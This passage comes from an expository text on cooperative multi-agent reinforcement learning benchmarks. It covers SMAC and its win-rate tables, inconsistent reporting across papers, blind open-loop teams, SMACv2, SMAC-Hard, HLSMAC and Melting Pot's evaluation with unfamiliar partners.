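The original paper compared four main algorithms. Three of them learn values: $Q_i$ estimates the future reward if agent $i$ takes a certain action, given its history. With IQL, each agent learns its own $Q_i$ and treats its teammates as part of the environment. VDN trains the agents together and assumes that the team's value is the sum of theirs:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i$$

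QMIX replaces the sum with a small network that also uses the full state, under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's value then never lowers the team's, so if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The agents can therefore learn together and still act separately. COMA, the fourth algorithm, trains the policies directly, using a central critic that estimates each agent's contribution.

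The table gives the win rates in percent. The averages in the last row are simple means of the rounded figures.

| Grade | Scenario | IQL | VDN | COMA | QMIX | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2s_vs_1sc: 2 Stalkers v. 1 Spine Crawler | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Easy | 2s3z: 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots on each side | 75 | 97 | 43 | 99 | 90 |
| Easy | 3s5z: 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots on each side | 10 | 84 | 1 | 97 | 42 |
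| Easy | 1c3s5z: the same plus 1 Colossus on each side | 21 | 91 | 31 | 97 | 81 |
| Easy | 10m_vs_11m: 10 Marines v. 11 | 34 | 97 | 7 | 97 | 12 |
| Hard | 2c_vs_64zg: 2 Colossi v. 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Hard | bane_vs_bane: 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings on each side | 99 | 94 | 64 | 85 | 43 |
| Hard | 5m_vs_6m: 5 Marines v. 6 | 49 | 70 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
| Hard | 3s_vs_5z: 3 Stalkers v. 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
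| Super hard | 3s5z_vs_3s6z: as 3s5z, with 1 extra enemy Zealot | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Super hard | 6h_vs_8z: 6 Hydralisks v. 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Super hard | 27m_vs_30m: 27 Marines v. 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Super hard | MMM2: mixed team of 10 v. 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Super hard | corridor: 6 Zealots v. 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | Average | 31 | 53 | 18 | 65 | 19 |

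QMIX came first or tied for first in 12 of the 14 scenarios, and its lead on MMM2 is too large to put down to chance. Small gaps mean little because each test consisted of 32 battles, which makes one battle worth about three percentage points. VDN's lead over QMIX on 3s_vs_5z is roughly one battle. The score for each of the four learning algorithms is its highest median in the last 250,000 training steps, which inflates all four scores.

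COMA did slightly worse on average than the hand-written rule. On bane_vs_bane, IQL beat the three methods that use centralised training.

The difficulty grades are based on these same results, so "easy" largely means easy for QMIX. COMA won only 1% of battles in 3s5z, which is graded easy. Several of SMAC's creators also helped create QMIX and COMA, so they could be suspected of tuning the benchmark to their own algorithms, a suspicion they had raised about other researchers' environments. COMA's poor results suggest that they did not simply design SMAC to favor their own work.

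### Why SMAC spread

Gorsane and colleagues found that 13 of the 75 publications they reviewed in 2022 tested their methods only on SMAC. SMAC has remained in use since. In *R3DM*, Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) based their claim of win rates up to 20% higher on tests in SMAC and SMACv2. *STAIRS-Former* (2026), which is about learning from recorded games, uses SMAC as its main benchmark, and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it a standard testbed.

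Nobody seems to have studied why SMAC caught on, but its design made it convenient. The win rate is easy to understand and has the same scale in every scenario, unlike the returns of the MuJoCo robots in Gym. The easy scenarios let researchers check that their code worked, and the super hard ones left plenty of room for improvement. SMAC also came with an evaluation protocol, under which users leave the maps and time limits unchanged, pause training every 10,000 steps for 32 test battles, and report the median of several runs. The original experiments used five runs, each of which took 8 to 16 hours on a single consumer graphics card. A university group could afford that, but nothing close to the computing power AlphaStar's league required.

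Samvelyan and colleagues also published the data from their individual runs, along with PyMARL, a library that implements IQL, VDN, COMA, QMIX and QTRAN. Someone with a new idea could change one part of QMIX and quickly compare the result with the original. PyMARL probably also helped to keep people on SMAC, since it worked only with that environment. *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that PyMARL also fixed many design choices, such as having all agents share the same network weights, and introduces EPyMARL, an extension that removes some of these limits.

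### The costs of a commercial game

SMAC's users depend on StarCraft II, a large program whose source code they cannot read or change. Michalski and colleagues put the download at about 3.7 gigabytes and the memory for each running copy at about 600 megabytes, much of it for features that SMAC never uses. On their computer, one step of the MMM2 scenario took 0.017 seconds, so two million steps on a single copy would take more than nine hours, not counting learning. To add a scenario, users have to work in Blizzard's map editor and create special versions of the units that do not fight back automatically.

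Game updates are a more serious problem for a benchmark. WhiRL, the research group behind SMAC, warns on its project page, *SMAC*, that performance "is not always comparable between versions" of StarCraft II. The results in the original paper come from version 4.6.2, and users who install 4.10 are playing a somewhat different game. WhiRL tells people who use the current version not to compare their scores with the published run data, which makes that data much less useful.

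Many groups responded by staying on the old version, 4.6.2, and *AIR* (2024) still used it. The experiments in *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ran on 4.6.2 "rather than the easier version 4.10". *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) chose it because the difficulty grades refer to that version, and predicts that the ranking of algorithms would change little on 4.10. *RiskQ* (2023) reports that its method did well on the MMM2 scenario in both versions, but one scenario is not enough to show whether the version affects the ranking.

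Scores can still differ between papers that use the same version, however. Gorsane and colleagues compared QMIX's published results on four scenarios after exactly two million training steps, and found larger differences between papers than those they associated with the game version. Like the MuJoCo scores of 2017, these results evidently depended on code and settings that the benchmark did not standardize.

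### SMAClite: the same battles without the game

Michalski and colleagues built SMAClite, an open-source imitation of SMAC in Python, to remove the dependence on Blizzard. It has the same observations and actions as SMAC. Short text files define its scenarios and units, so a user can change a soldier's health by editing one number. SMAClite needs about 100 megabytes of memory. The pure Python version is 38% to 557% slower than StarCraft II, depending on the scenario, but with an optional C++ add-on, each step takes 17% to 51% less time than in SMAC.

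To test whether SMAClite poses the same challenge as SMAC, Michalski and colleagues trained nine algorithms on six scenarios with five seeds each. The algorithms ranked largely as they had in published SMAC results. The researchers then moved one trained team per scenario into SMAC without further training. All six teams did better there than barely trained versions of themselves, which the researchers took as evidence that the two environments require similar skills.

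The size of the drop suggests more caution. The team for 3s5z had an average return of 20 in SMAClite and 9 in SMAC. For corridor, the return fell from 20 to 4.5, only about one point more than at the start of training. A team can also collect many of these points without winning.

Small differences in the rules explain part of the gap. Attacks in SMAClite land instantly, while StarCraft II plays a short animation first, so kiting is harder in SMAClite. SMAC also deducts reward when an enemy recovers health, probably by accident, and SMAClite does not. On MMM2, agents trained in SMAClite exploited this by killing the enemy's healer last, so that it kept healing units they could damage again for more reward. They averaged nearly 25 points, although the intended maximum is 20. SMAClite is useful for running experiments with little compute and for designing new battles, but its scores can't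 be used in place of SMAC's.

Michalski and colleagues opened their 2023 paper with the words "There is a lack of standard benchmarks", four years after SMAC set out to provide one. They acknowledged that SMAC was widely used, but saw no consensus on a standard for cooperative agents and noted that one recent benchmarking paper used five different environments.

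## Did the StarCraft benchmark measure coordination?

By 2021, the best published algorithms won all or nearly all of their battles on most of SMAC's popular scenarios, or maps. Such a benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that it no longer separates good methods from better ones. SMAC was meant to test whether agents can coordinate when each sees only part of the battle, but high scores did not prove that they had learned to do so. An algorithm could also look good because its inventors reported only convenient maps, or because its agents had memorised a battle that hardly ever changes.

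### What 75 papers reported

The evidence of saturation comes from Gorsane and colleagues, who recorded by hand how methods were tested in 75 papers on cooperative deep MARL accepted for publication between 2016 and 2022.

They looked most closely at QMIX, the algorithm that appeared most often, whose published scores differ widely even on the same map. On MMM2, a battle between mixed teams of 10 and 12 units, the game version and the length of training explained some of the disagreement. The rest remained even among papers that matched on every setting they reported, so it must come from unreported details of code or testing. As with the MuJoCo robots, a new method may therefore be beating a poor implementation of its competitor.

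A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not state how often researchers tested their policies during training, or over how many battles. An ablation study removes one part of a new method at a time to find out which part produces the gain. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no such study, which was an improvement on earlier years.

### How six maps can erase a lead

SMAC has 23 maps, and its users never agreed on which ones a paper must report, so authors can run many maps and publish only the ones that suit them. To find out how much this could matter, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data that Samvelyan and colleagues had released with the original benchmark, which cover five training runs of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps. With all 14 maps included, they confirmed that QMIX was the best of the four. When they kept only six maps, a normal number for a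 paper at the time, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

The published win rates, in percent, show where the lead went:

| Map | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100 | 100 |
| bane_vs_bane | 94 | 85 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 91 | 87 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 3 |
| corridor | 0 | 1 |
| Average of these six | 59 | 58 |
| Average of all 14 | 53 | 65 |

Nearly all of QMIX's advantage comes from three other maps, MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg, where it led by 37 to 68 points. The selection of six maps doesn't look suspicious. Gorsane and colleagues describe it as two easy, two medium and two hard maps, which was a common mix, although only one of the six is easy by SMAC's own grades.

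There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14. VDN's average published win rate equals or exceeds QMIX's in 125 of them, or about 4%. A random selection would therefore rarely reverse the ranking, but an author who tried out selections after seeing the results could find one that did without much trouble. The reanalysis does not show that anyone has done this.

### The protocol

Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of an environment to set a compulsory minimum set of maps, so that authors no longer choose them. They propose defaults for everything else. Each algorithm gets ten training runs per map. Off-policy algorithms such as QMIX, which reuse stored experience, train for 2 million steps, while on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn only from fresh experience, train for 20 million. Tests during training follow SMAC's schedule of 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. Researchers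 then take the best joint policy found during training and test it over 320 episodes. Finally, they rescale the returns on each map so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and pool the results across maps.

To illustrate the main statistics, suppose that algorithm A's four training runs on one map have rescaled scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and algorithm B's four have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

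The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a single lucky or disastrous run cannot dominate the comparison. A's remaining scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so its interquartile mean is 0.65, and B's is 0.5.

The *bootstrap interval* shows how far such a figure might move if someone repeated the experiment. A computer picks four scores at random from A's four, putting each one back before picking the next, so some can turn up twice and others not at all. A draw of 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 has an interquartile mean of 0.45. After thousands of draws, the 95% interval is the middle 95% of the results. For A it runs from 0.2 to 0.9, because about 5% of draws contain 0.2 at least three times and another 5% contain 0.9 at least three times. We therefore learn almost nothing from four runs on one map, which is a good argument for using ten runs and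 pooling many maps. With several maps, the computer draws separately for each so that every map keeps its weight, a method called a stratified bootstrap.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B on the same map, averaged over maps. Here A wins 10 of the 16 possible pairs, or 62.5%. A value of 50% would mean no difference. This probability measures how often A wins but not by how much.

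These tools also have weaknesses. The interquartile mean left out A's failed run, which may be the most important fact for somebody who can train only once. The protocol therefore also includes performance profiles, which plot the full spread of scores. The rescaling depends on which algorithms are compared, so rescaled scores from two papers are not comparable. It also stretches the scores on a map where every algorithm nearly fails to the same scale as those on other maps. Publishing the raw data, as the protocol requires, lets readers undo the rescaling. Computing time is probably the biggest obstacle. Ten runs of four algorithms on 14 maps make 560 runs, and at the 8 to 16 hours that a run took in 2019, they would occupy one graphics card for six months to a year.

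Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the collection. Published QMIX scores still disagreed, except on easy maps that are trivial for newer algorithms. The share of papers reporting the number of evaluation runs had fallen from 75% in 2021 to 63%, and the share reporting uncertainty had barely changed. More encouragingly, authors were using fewer easy maps and had stopped using COMA as a baseline. These results can't show whether the protocol works, because Gorsane and colleagues released it in September 2022, too late for most of these papers to adopt it.

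### Teams that could not see the battle

Better statistics would not help if the maps tested the wrong thing. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues checked this by training agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step, with no information about enemies, teammates or even their own health. Such a policy is *open-loop*, meaning that it chooses actions by time step and cannot react to events in the game. The learning algorithm still had access to the full state during training, as centralised training allows.

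Blind teams trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic, did as well as teams that could see on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. They did clearly worse on 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m but still won often. They learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but blind teams trained with QMIX did well there and on MMM2. Blind teams failed with both algorithms on only four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor.

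This is possible because the original maps hardly vary. The same units start in the same places every time, and the enemy follows the same marching order. Suppose that the starting state $s_0$ is always identical and that each next state depends only on the current state and the joint action:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

If the team's policies also contain no randomness, every battle unfolds in the same way. Agent $i$ takes the same action at step $t$ in every battle, so its policy reduces to a list of actions, $a^i_t = g^i(t)$. To look up its action, an agent needs only its number and the time step.

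Partial observability then stops mattering. A soldier does not need to see the enemy behind a hill at step 40 if that enemy stands there at step 40 in every battle. The team does not need to communicate either, because three Stalkers that must agree on a target can each have memorised "fourth Zealot" for the same step. Even without memorisation, SMAC's agents have little to tell one another, because they can see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice, and the other agent can neither see nor infer it.

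A second experiment tested how well the time step alone could predict the values that trained QMIX networks assign to situations. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of the episode. This is weaker evidence than the blind teams' results, because the remaining reward tends to shrink as any battle goes on, and the time step alone would predict much of that decline.

Blind teams did worse overall, so sight is useful on many maps. Finding a winning list of actions is also difficult, because the agents' choices have to fit together and the algorithm has to discover tactics such as focus fire by trial and error. SMAC tested whether algorithms could find coordinated behaviour, but on most maps it did not test whether agents could adapt that behaviour to what they saw, which is the reason for having separate agents with limited vision.

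### Randomised battles

SMACv2, the benchmark that Ellis and colleagues built in response, changes the battle every time. It picks each unit's type at random from three, and both sides get the same mix apart from any extra enemies. The armies start either at random positions that mirror each other or with the agents in the middle and enemies on the diagonals around them. Each type of unit has its own sight and attack range. The 15 scenarios range from 5 units against 5 to 20 against 23.

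Blind teams could not learn a good policy on any of the scenarios. After 10 million steps of training, with three seeds per algorithm, teams that could see had moderate success against armies of equal size but won very few battles against larger ones. MAPPO did almost exactly as well as IPPO, in which each agent learns with PPO on its own, so access to the full state during training helped MAPPO little, even with the randomness.

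For a stricter test, Ellis and colleagues restricted what agents can see of the enemy. The first agent to spot an enemy can see it whenever it is in range. Every other agent can see that enemy only with probability $p$, decided once per battle, and the recommended value of $p$ is zero. They also removed the list of possible attacks, because agents could use it to work out where hidden enemies are. With six agents against five enemies, teams came close to solving some of the scenarios when $p$ was 1 but struggled to reach modest win rates when it was 0. Raising $p$ to 0.5 hardly helped. The gap between the results at 1 and 0 is the best evidence in these experiments that agents can do badly at a StarCraft task because they fail to share what they know.

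*Two-Bridge* (2026), which introduces a larger StarCraft II map, objects that this kind of blindness is artificial because it comes from a random draw rather than the enemy's distance. Randomness also does not always make learning harder. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gave agents only rare rewards and found that ordinary algorithms performed better on SMACv2 than on the original maps, perhaps because varied battles lead agents to explore.

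### Which benchmarks need memory and teammates?

Win rates cannot show how a team wins. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how trained teams behaved in 37 scenarios. They trained IPPO and MAPPO with ten seeds, using both networks with memory and networks that react only to the current observation.

Their test for memory has two conditions: the teams with a memory must score significantly higher, and their actions must depend on the past. A companion measure records how far the current observation alone predicts an action. The other three diagnostics look for links between agents. One asks whether two agents' simultaneous actions are related beyond what their current observations explain. Another asks whether one agent's past helps to predict a teammate's next action. The last concerns private information:

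$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = \frac{I(h^i;\, a^j \mid h^j)}{H(a^j \mid h^j)}$$

Here $h^i$ and $h^j$ are the histories of agents $i$ and $j$, meaning everything each has seen and done. $H$ is the uncertainty about $j$'s action that remains once we know $j$'s own history, and $I$ is the part of that uncertainty that $i$'s history removes. Tessera and colleagues counted a link as present if any agent, under any of the algorithms, scored above the average for data with shuffled actions.

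The suites cover a range of tasks. In MPE, particles move around a flat world. SMAX is a fast remake of SMAC for graphics processors. In MaBrax, several agents share control of one robot's joints. In Overcooked, the agents are cooks in a kitchen, and the second version hides some information from them. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test.

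| Suite | Memory helps | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous actions linked | Past actions linked to later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2 style | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
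| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory improved the score in fewer than half of the scenarios, although every scenario is supposed to test cooperation and most hide part of the state. The StarCraft-style maps did better than most on this test. That result can be reconciled with the experiment with blind teams, because a network with a memory can count steps and may use that count to play back a fixed list of actions. SMAX is also a different program from SMAC, so results may not carry over from one to the other.

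The original and SMACv2-style maps passed the private-information test equally often. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have achieved its aim, but that conclusion is shaky because they tested only three SMACv2-style scenarios. The measure also has a problem, because a finished policy acts only on its own history. Once we know all of $h^j$, a teammate's history can add nothing, so the exact PIF should be zero. Positive estimates can arise because the researchers had to approximate the histories and work with limited data. The jump from 1 in 5 to 9 in 11 when Overcooked gained hidden information suggests that the measure detects something real, but a positive result does not prove that a task requires agents to share information.

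A negative result also proves little. Hanabi is a classic benchmark for reasoning about hidden information, yet it failed three of the four tests. Memory brought no significant gain, which Tessera and colleagues attribute to IPPO and MAPPO not learning to use it well. The lack of linked simultaneous actions is expected because Hanabi's players take turns. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what these algorithms learn, and that better ones might behave differently in the same scenario.

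### New opponents and new goals

SMACv2 did not change the enemy's order to march, and *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that teams exploit it. On the 3s5z_vs_3s6z map, enemy Zealots march to the agents' starting point and get stuck there, so a team can hide, wait and kill the enemies one at a time. SMAC-Hard replaces the single enemy script with several, written with the help of a language model, and picks one at random for each battle.

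On 10m_vs_11m, QMIX and MAPPO learned to win all or nearly all battles against an enemy that always attacks the nearest Marine, and against one that always attacks the weakest. When the enemy switched between the two at random, their win rates after 2 million steps were 37% and 39%. A wounded Marine should retreat from an enemy that attacks the nearest Marine, but can act as bait for one that attacks the weakest.

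Deng and colleagues also trained four algorithms on the original maps for 10 million steps and then tested them against the new opponents without further training. All four lost every battle on 12 of the 23 maps. The main exceptions were the maps on which Stalkers fight Zealots. On 3s_vs_5z, the battle that requires kiting, QMIX won 53% of the time and a related algorithm, QPLEX, won 86%. On the easier 3s_vs_3z, they won 34% and 36%. Deng and colleagues argue that a team can win the easier map by charging in, while the harder one forces it to learn a skill that works against any Zealot.

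*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the goals instead. Its 12 maps are based on the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a collection of Chinese proverbs about cunning in war. In one, 14 enemies are destroying the agents' base, and the agents' seven Zealots are too far away to save it. The agents have to threaten the enemy's own base, which makes the attackers turn back and arrive in small groups. Of 21 algorithms, one won every test battle on this map and most won none. Across all 12 maps, nearly 80% of algorithm-map pairings produced no wins. The researchers used each algorithm's default settings, so tuning might reduce that share.

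Even here, the win rate can be misleading. On a map designed around a hidden attack, one algorithm won 93% of battles without using that tactic. Hong and colleagues therefore added other measures, such as how often units use their special abilities. On a map where human experts lower a gate once and raise it once, the algorithms usually did so hundreds of times.

### Why the old maps survive, and what can be said for them

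Nobody seems to have counted how often papers used each version since 2022, but the original maps are still in use. *MA-JEPA* (2026) makes its main comparison on eight of them, including 2s_vs_1sc and 2s3z. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) uses five, plus three from SMACv2. *MARPO* (2025) combines original maps with some from SMAC-Hard. *SLICR* (2026) uses SMAC-Hard with trained teams as opponents.

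Papers also still test on different sets of maps. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports results on nearly 20 maps and lists earlier papers that used between 4 and 11. It also keeps names such as MMM2 for randomised SMACv2 versions of the maps, so a reader could easily compare its scores with results from a different task by mistake.

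SMAC still deserves credit for being open to outside checks. Gorsane and colleagues could expose the disagreement over QMIX only because dozens of groups had run it on the same maps, and they could show the effect of choosing maps only because Samvelyan and colleagues had published their raw data. Ellis and colleagues could test agents with their observations withheld because anyone can install the game. Three of SMAC's creators, including Samvelyan, worked on that study. If each group had used its own private battle, some of those battles would surely have been just as predictable, and no outsider could have found out. The 2016 double merge, which ran on proprietary software, was never checked in this way.

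But nobody published the blind-team results until SMAC was more than three years old and had over 600 citations. A flaw in a shared test also biases everyone's results in the same direction, while flaws in separate tests may partly cancel out. Both Gorsane and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues therefore recommend testing on more than one benchmark.

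## Why is it harder to agree on a test when several agents learn?

A simulated cheetah's score depends on its policy, the physics and the track. SMAC adds teammates and enemies, but one method trains the whole team and a script controls the enemies, so researchers can still credit the score to the method. They can't do this when agents have separate rewards and come from different developers, because a policy's score then depends on which other agents are present, and benchmark designers have no neutral way to choose them.

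### One merge, four winners

Suppose two cars reach a merge at the same moment, one from the left and one from the right, and each driver either goes or yields. If only one goes, the driver who goes gets 3 points and the one who yields gets 1. If both yield, they wait and get nothing. If both go, they crash and get −10 each.

One developer trains drivers in self-play, and they settle on convention A, in which the left car goes. Another developer's drivers settle on convention B, in which the right car goes. Each driver comes from the left half the time, so drivers who share a convention average $(3+1)/2 = 2$ points. When an A driver meets a B driver, both go and crash if the A driver is on the left, and both yield if the A driver is on the right, so each driver averages $(-10+0)/2 = -5$ points.

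Neither developer has made a mistake. Both conventions are *equilibria*, meaning that no driver can gain by changing its own behaviour while the other sticks to the convention. (In a third equilibrium, each driver ignores the sides and goes with probability 3/14, which earns only about 0.2 points.) Two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds could learn different conventions, one A and the other B. Extra seeds helped expose unreliable scores on the MuJoCo robots, but here they would not reveal this difference, because every run would score 2.

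Two simpler drivers, one that always yields and one that always goes, make the problem worse. The table shows the tested driver's average points with each kind of partner.

| Tested driver | Partner follows A | Partner follows B | Partner always yields | Partner always goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 2 | −5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Follows B | −5 | 2 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Always yields | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
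| Always goes | −3.5 | −3.5 | 3 | −10 |

Every column has a different winner. Mixed traffic doesn't settle the matter either. If a share $p$ of the other drivers follows A and the rest follow B, an A driver averages

$$2p - 5(1-p) = 7p - 5$$

while the driver that always yields gets 0.5 whatever $p$ is. The A driver comes first if $p$ is above 79%, the B driver if it is below 21%, and the cautious driver anywhere in between. A benchmark can name the best driver only after somebody has chosen $p$.

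Competitive games add a further complication because wins can form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose a tournament has three entrants, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Each wins half of its games. If two more entrants that always play rock join, paper wins three quarters of its games and scissors only a quarter, although neither has changed. The chess rating system Elo turns results like these into one number per player. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, point out that such methods rely on averaging and are therefore highly sensitive to cycles. An alternative, Nash averaging, weights opponents so that extra copies of rock make no difference, but it takes a lot of computation.

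In MARL-BattleGrounds, their team-combat benchmark, Hawili and colleagues compromise by rating each entrant against the nine strongest so far. A challenger that does better than the weakest of the nine replaces it. Ratings are centred on 1,200, the average of the field. A policy's rating can therefore fall from one season to the next just because its opponents have improved.

They also tested how much partners matter within a team. They took their best policy, a team of five agents trained together, and replaced one agent at a time with one that had learned the same role by a different method. Of the 25 replacements, 24 worsened the team's result by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game, in games that end at 20 points. With four of them, the team lost more often than it won. The remaining teammates did not adjust to the replacement and kept almost exactly their usual positions. Even when agents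 share a goal, then, their scores depend on their partners if they did not train together.

### Melting Pot: choosing the strangers in advance

Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, is the most developed answer to this problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) opens with the complaint that MARL had no broadly accepted test set. Its leading example is a manufacturer of self-driving cars that needs a fleet able to cope with two situations, because it does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or will soon dominate the road.

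A test in Melting Pot has two parts. The *substrate* is the world, including its map, objects and rules. The *background population* is a set of bots that the benchmark's designers trained beforehand. Researchers may train their own agents, the *focal population*, on the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the bots. The test then puts the two groups together, and the focal agents get no further training.

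The score is the average return of the focal agents:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

Of the $N$ players, $m$ are focal. Player $i$ has return $R_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that player is focal and 0 if it is a bot, so the bots' returns do not count.

A test is in *resident* mode when most players are focal agents and in *visitor* mode when most are bots. In the merge example, if ten drivers all meet one another equally often, nine A drivers and one B driver give the A drivers an average of $(8 \times 2 - 5)/9$, or about 1.2 points. A single A driver among nine B drivers averages −5. A third mode, *universalization*, fills every place with copies of one policy. It exposes populations in which one agent has learned to do one job only because another agent reliably does a different one.

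Raw returns differ greatly between substrates, so Melting Pot rescales them from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an *exploiter*, an agent trained directly on the test scenario.

The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 test scenarios on 21 substrates, or game environments. Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms for a billion steps on each substrate, along with "prosocial" variants whose agents shared their rewards. Agents that scored well in training often did poorly in the tests. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to take a risk, two of the prosocial variants did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Driving policies can also overfit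 to their training partners. In Clean Up, however, where somebody has to clean a river before berries will grow, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. One test resembles the merge. Sixteen players grow berries in three colours, and each colour ripens faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. Players earn 2 points for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Four focal agents that prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. The four should go along with green, because they can't turn the whole field red and a mixed field ripens slowly.

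The ranking of algorithms changed between the 2021 and 2022 versions. A3C, the simplest of the three, was renamed and went from last to first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason for its rise was a new layer that rescales rewards, which the 2021 winner already had. If so, the 2021 ranking partly reflected an implementation detail, as comparisons on the MuJoCo robots had.

They also warn that the rescaled scores can mislead. In the Coins substrate, the random agent did so badly that every algorithm looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the competent bots' way.

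A public contest tested Melting Pot's design. According to Tešić and colleagues, 23 teams entered, and the organisers ran the final submissions on 51 held-out scenarios. The winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates, which was possible because the substrates are public and only the bots are secret. Tešić and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each entry's social abilities. Top entries tended to do well in scenarios that did not require those abilities, and some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better cooperators. The estimates depend on how people labelled the demands of each scenario, but they are a good reason not to equate a high score with cooperation.

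Researchers have since applied the design to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used the same resident and visitor modes in five text-based worlds, including haggling and labour disputes. The organisers ranked entries by Elo and then had the top five play with one another, so the winner depended partly on who else had reached the final.

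Melting Pot tests agents with a public, reusable set of partners, but DeepMind still chose those partners. A high score means that agents perform well with DeepMind's bots, but it doesn't show how well they would perform with people.

Some papers that use Melting Pot leave out the test scenarios that make it distinctive. *CoDreamer* (2024), which introduces a method for agents that communicate, uses four of Melting Pot's substrates without the scenarios and adds up all the players' rewards, which makes each game fully cooperative. That is a reasonable way to study teamwork, but two papers that report results on Melting Pot may have measured quite different things. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer and faster suite, credits Melting Pot with being the first standardised benchmark for social dilemmas that play out over many steps.

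### Tasks that do not fit one method

Researchers have struggled to agree on a test even for fully cooperative tasks, where partners need not be a problem. One reason is that the tasks have little in common. Agents may or may not share a reward, and there may be two of them or dozens. They may choose from a short list of actions, as units in SMAC do, or set a continuous quantity such as a torque.

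Algorithms often suit only some of these tasks. MADDPG needs continuous actions, so it relies on a mathematical workaround for tasks with discrete ones. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) believe that this workaround caused its very low scores on their grid-world tasks. A suite of such tasks would therefore rank MADDPG low for reasons that have little to do with cooperation.

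In an early attempt at a broad comparison, Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, including five SMAC maps and tasks from two new environments. In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents on a grid must often cooperate to pick up food. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots carry shelves to workstations and earn a reward only for completed deliveries. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one task per environment and used five seeds. They gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many training steps as off-policy ones.

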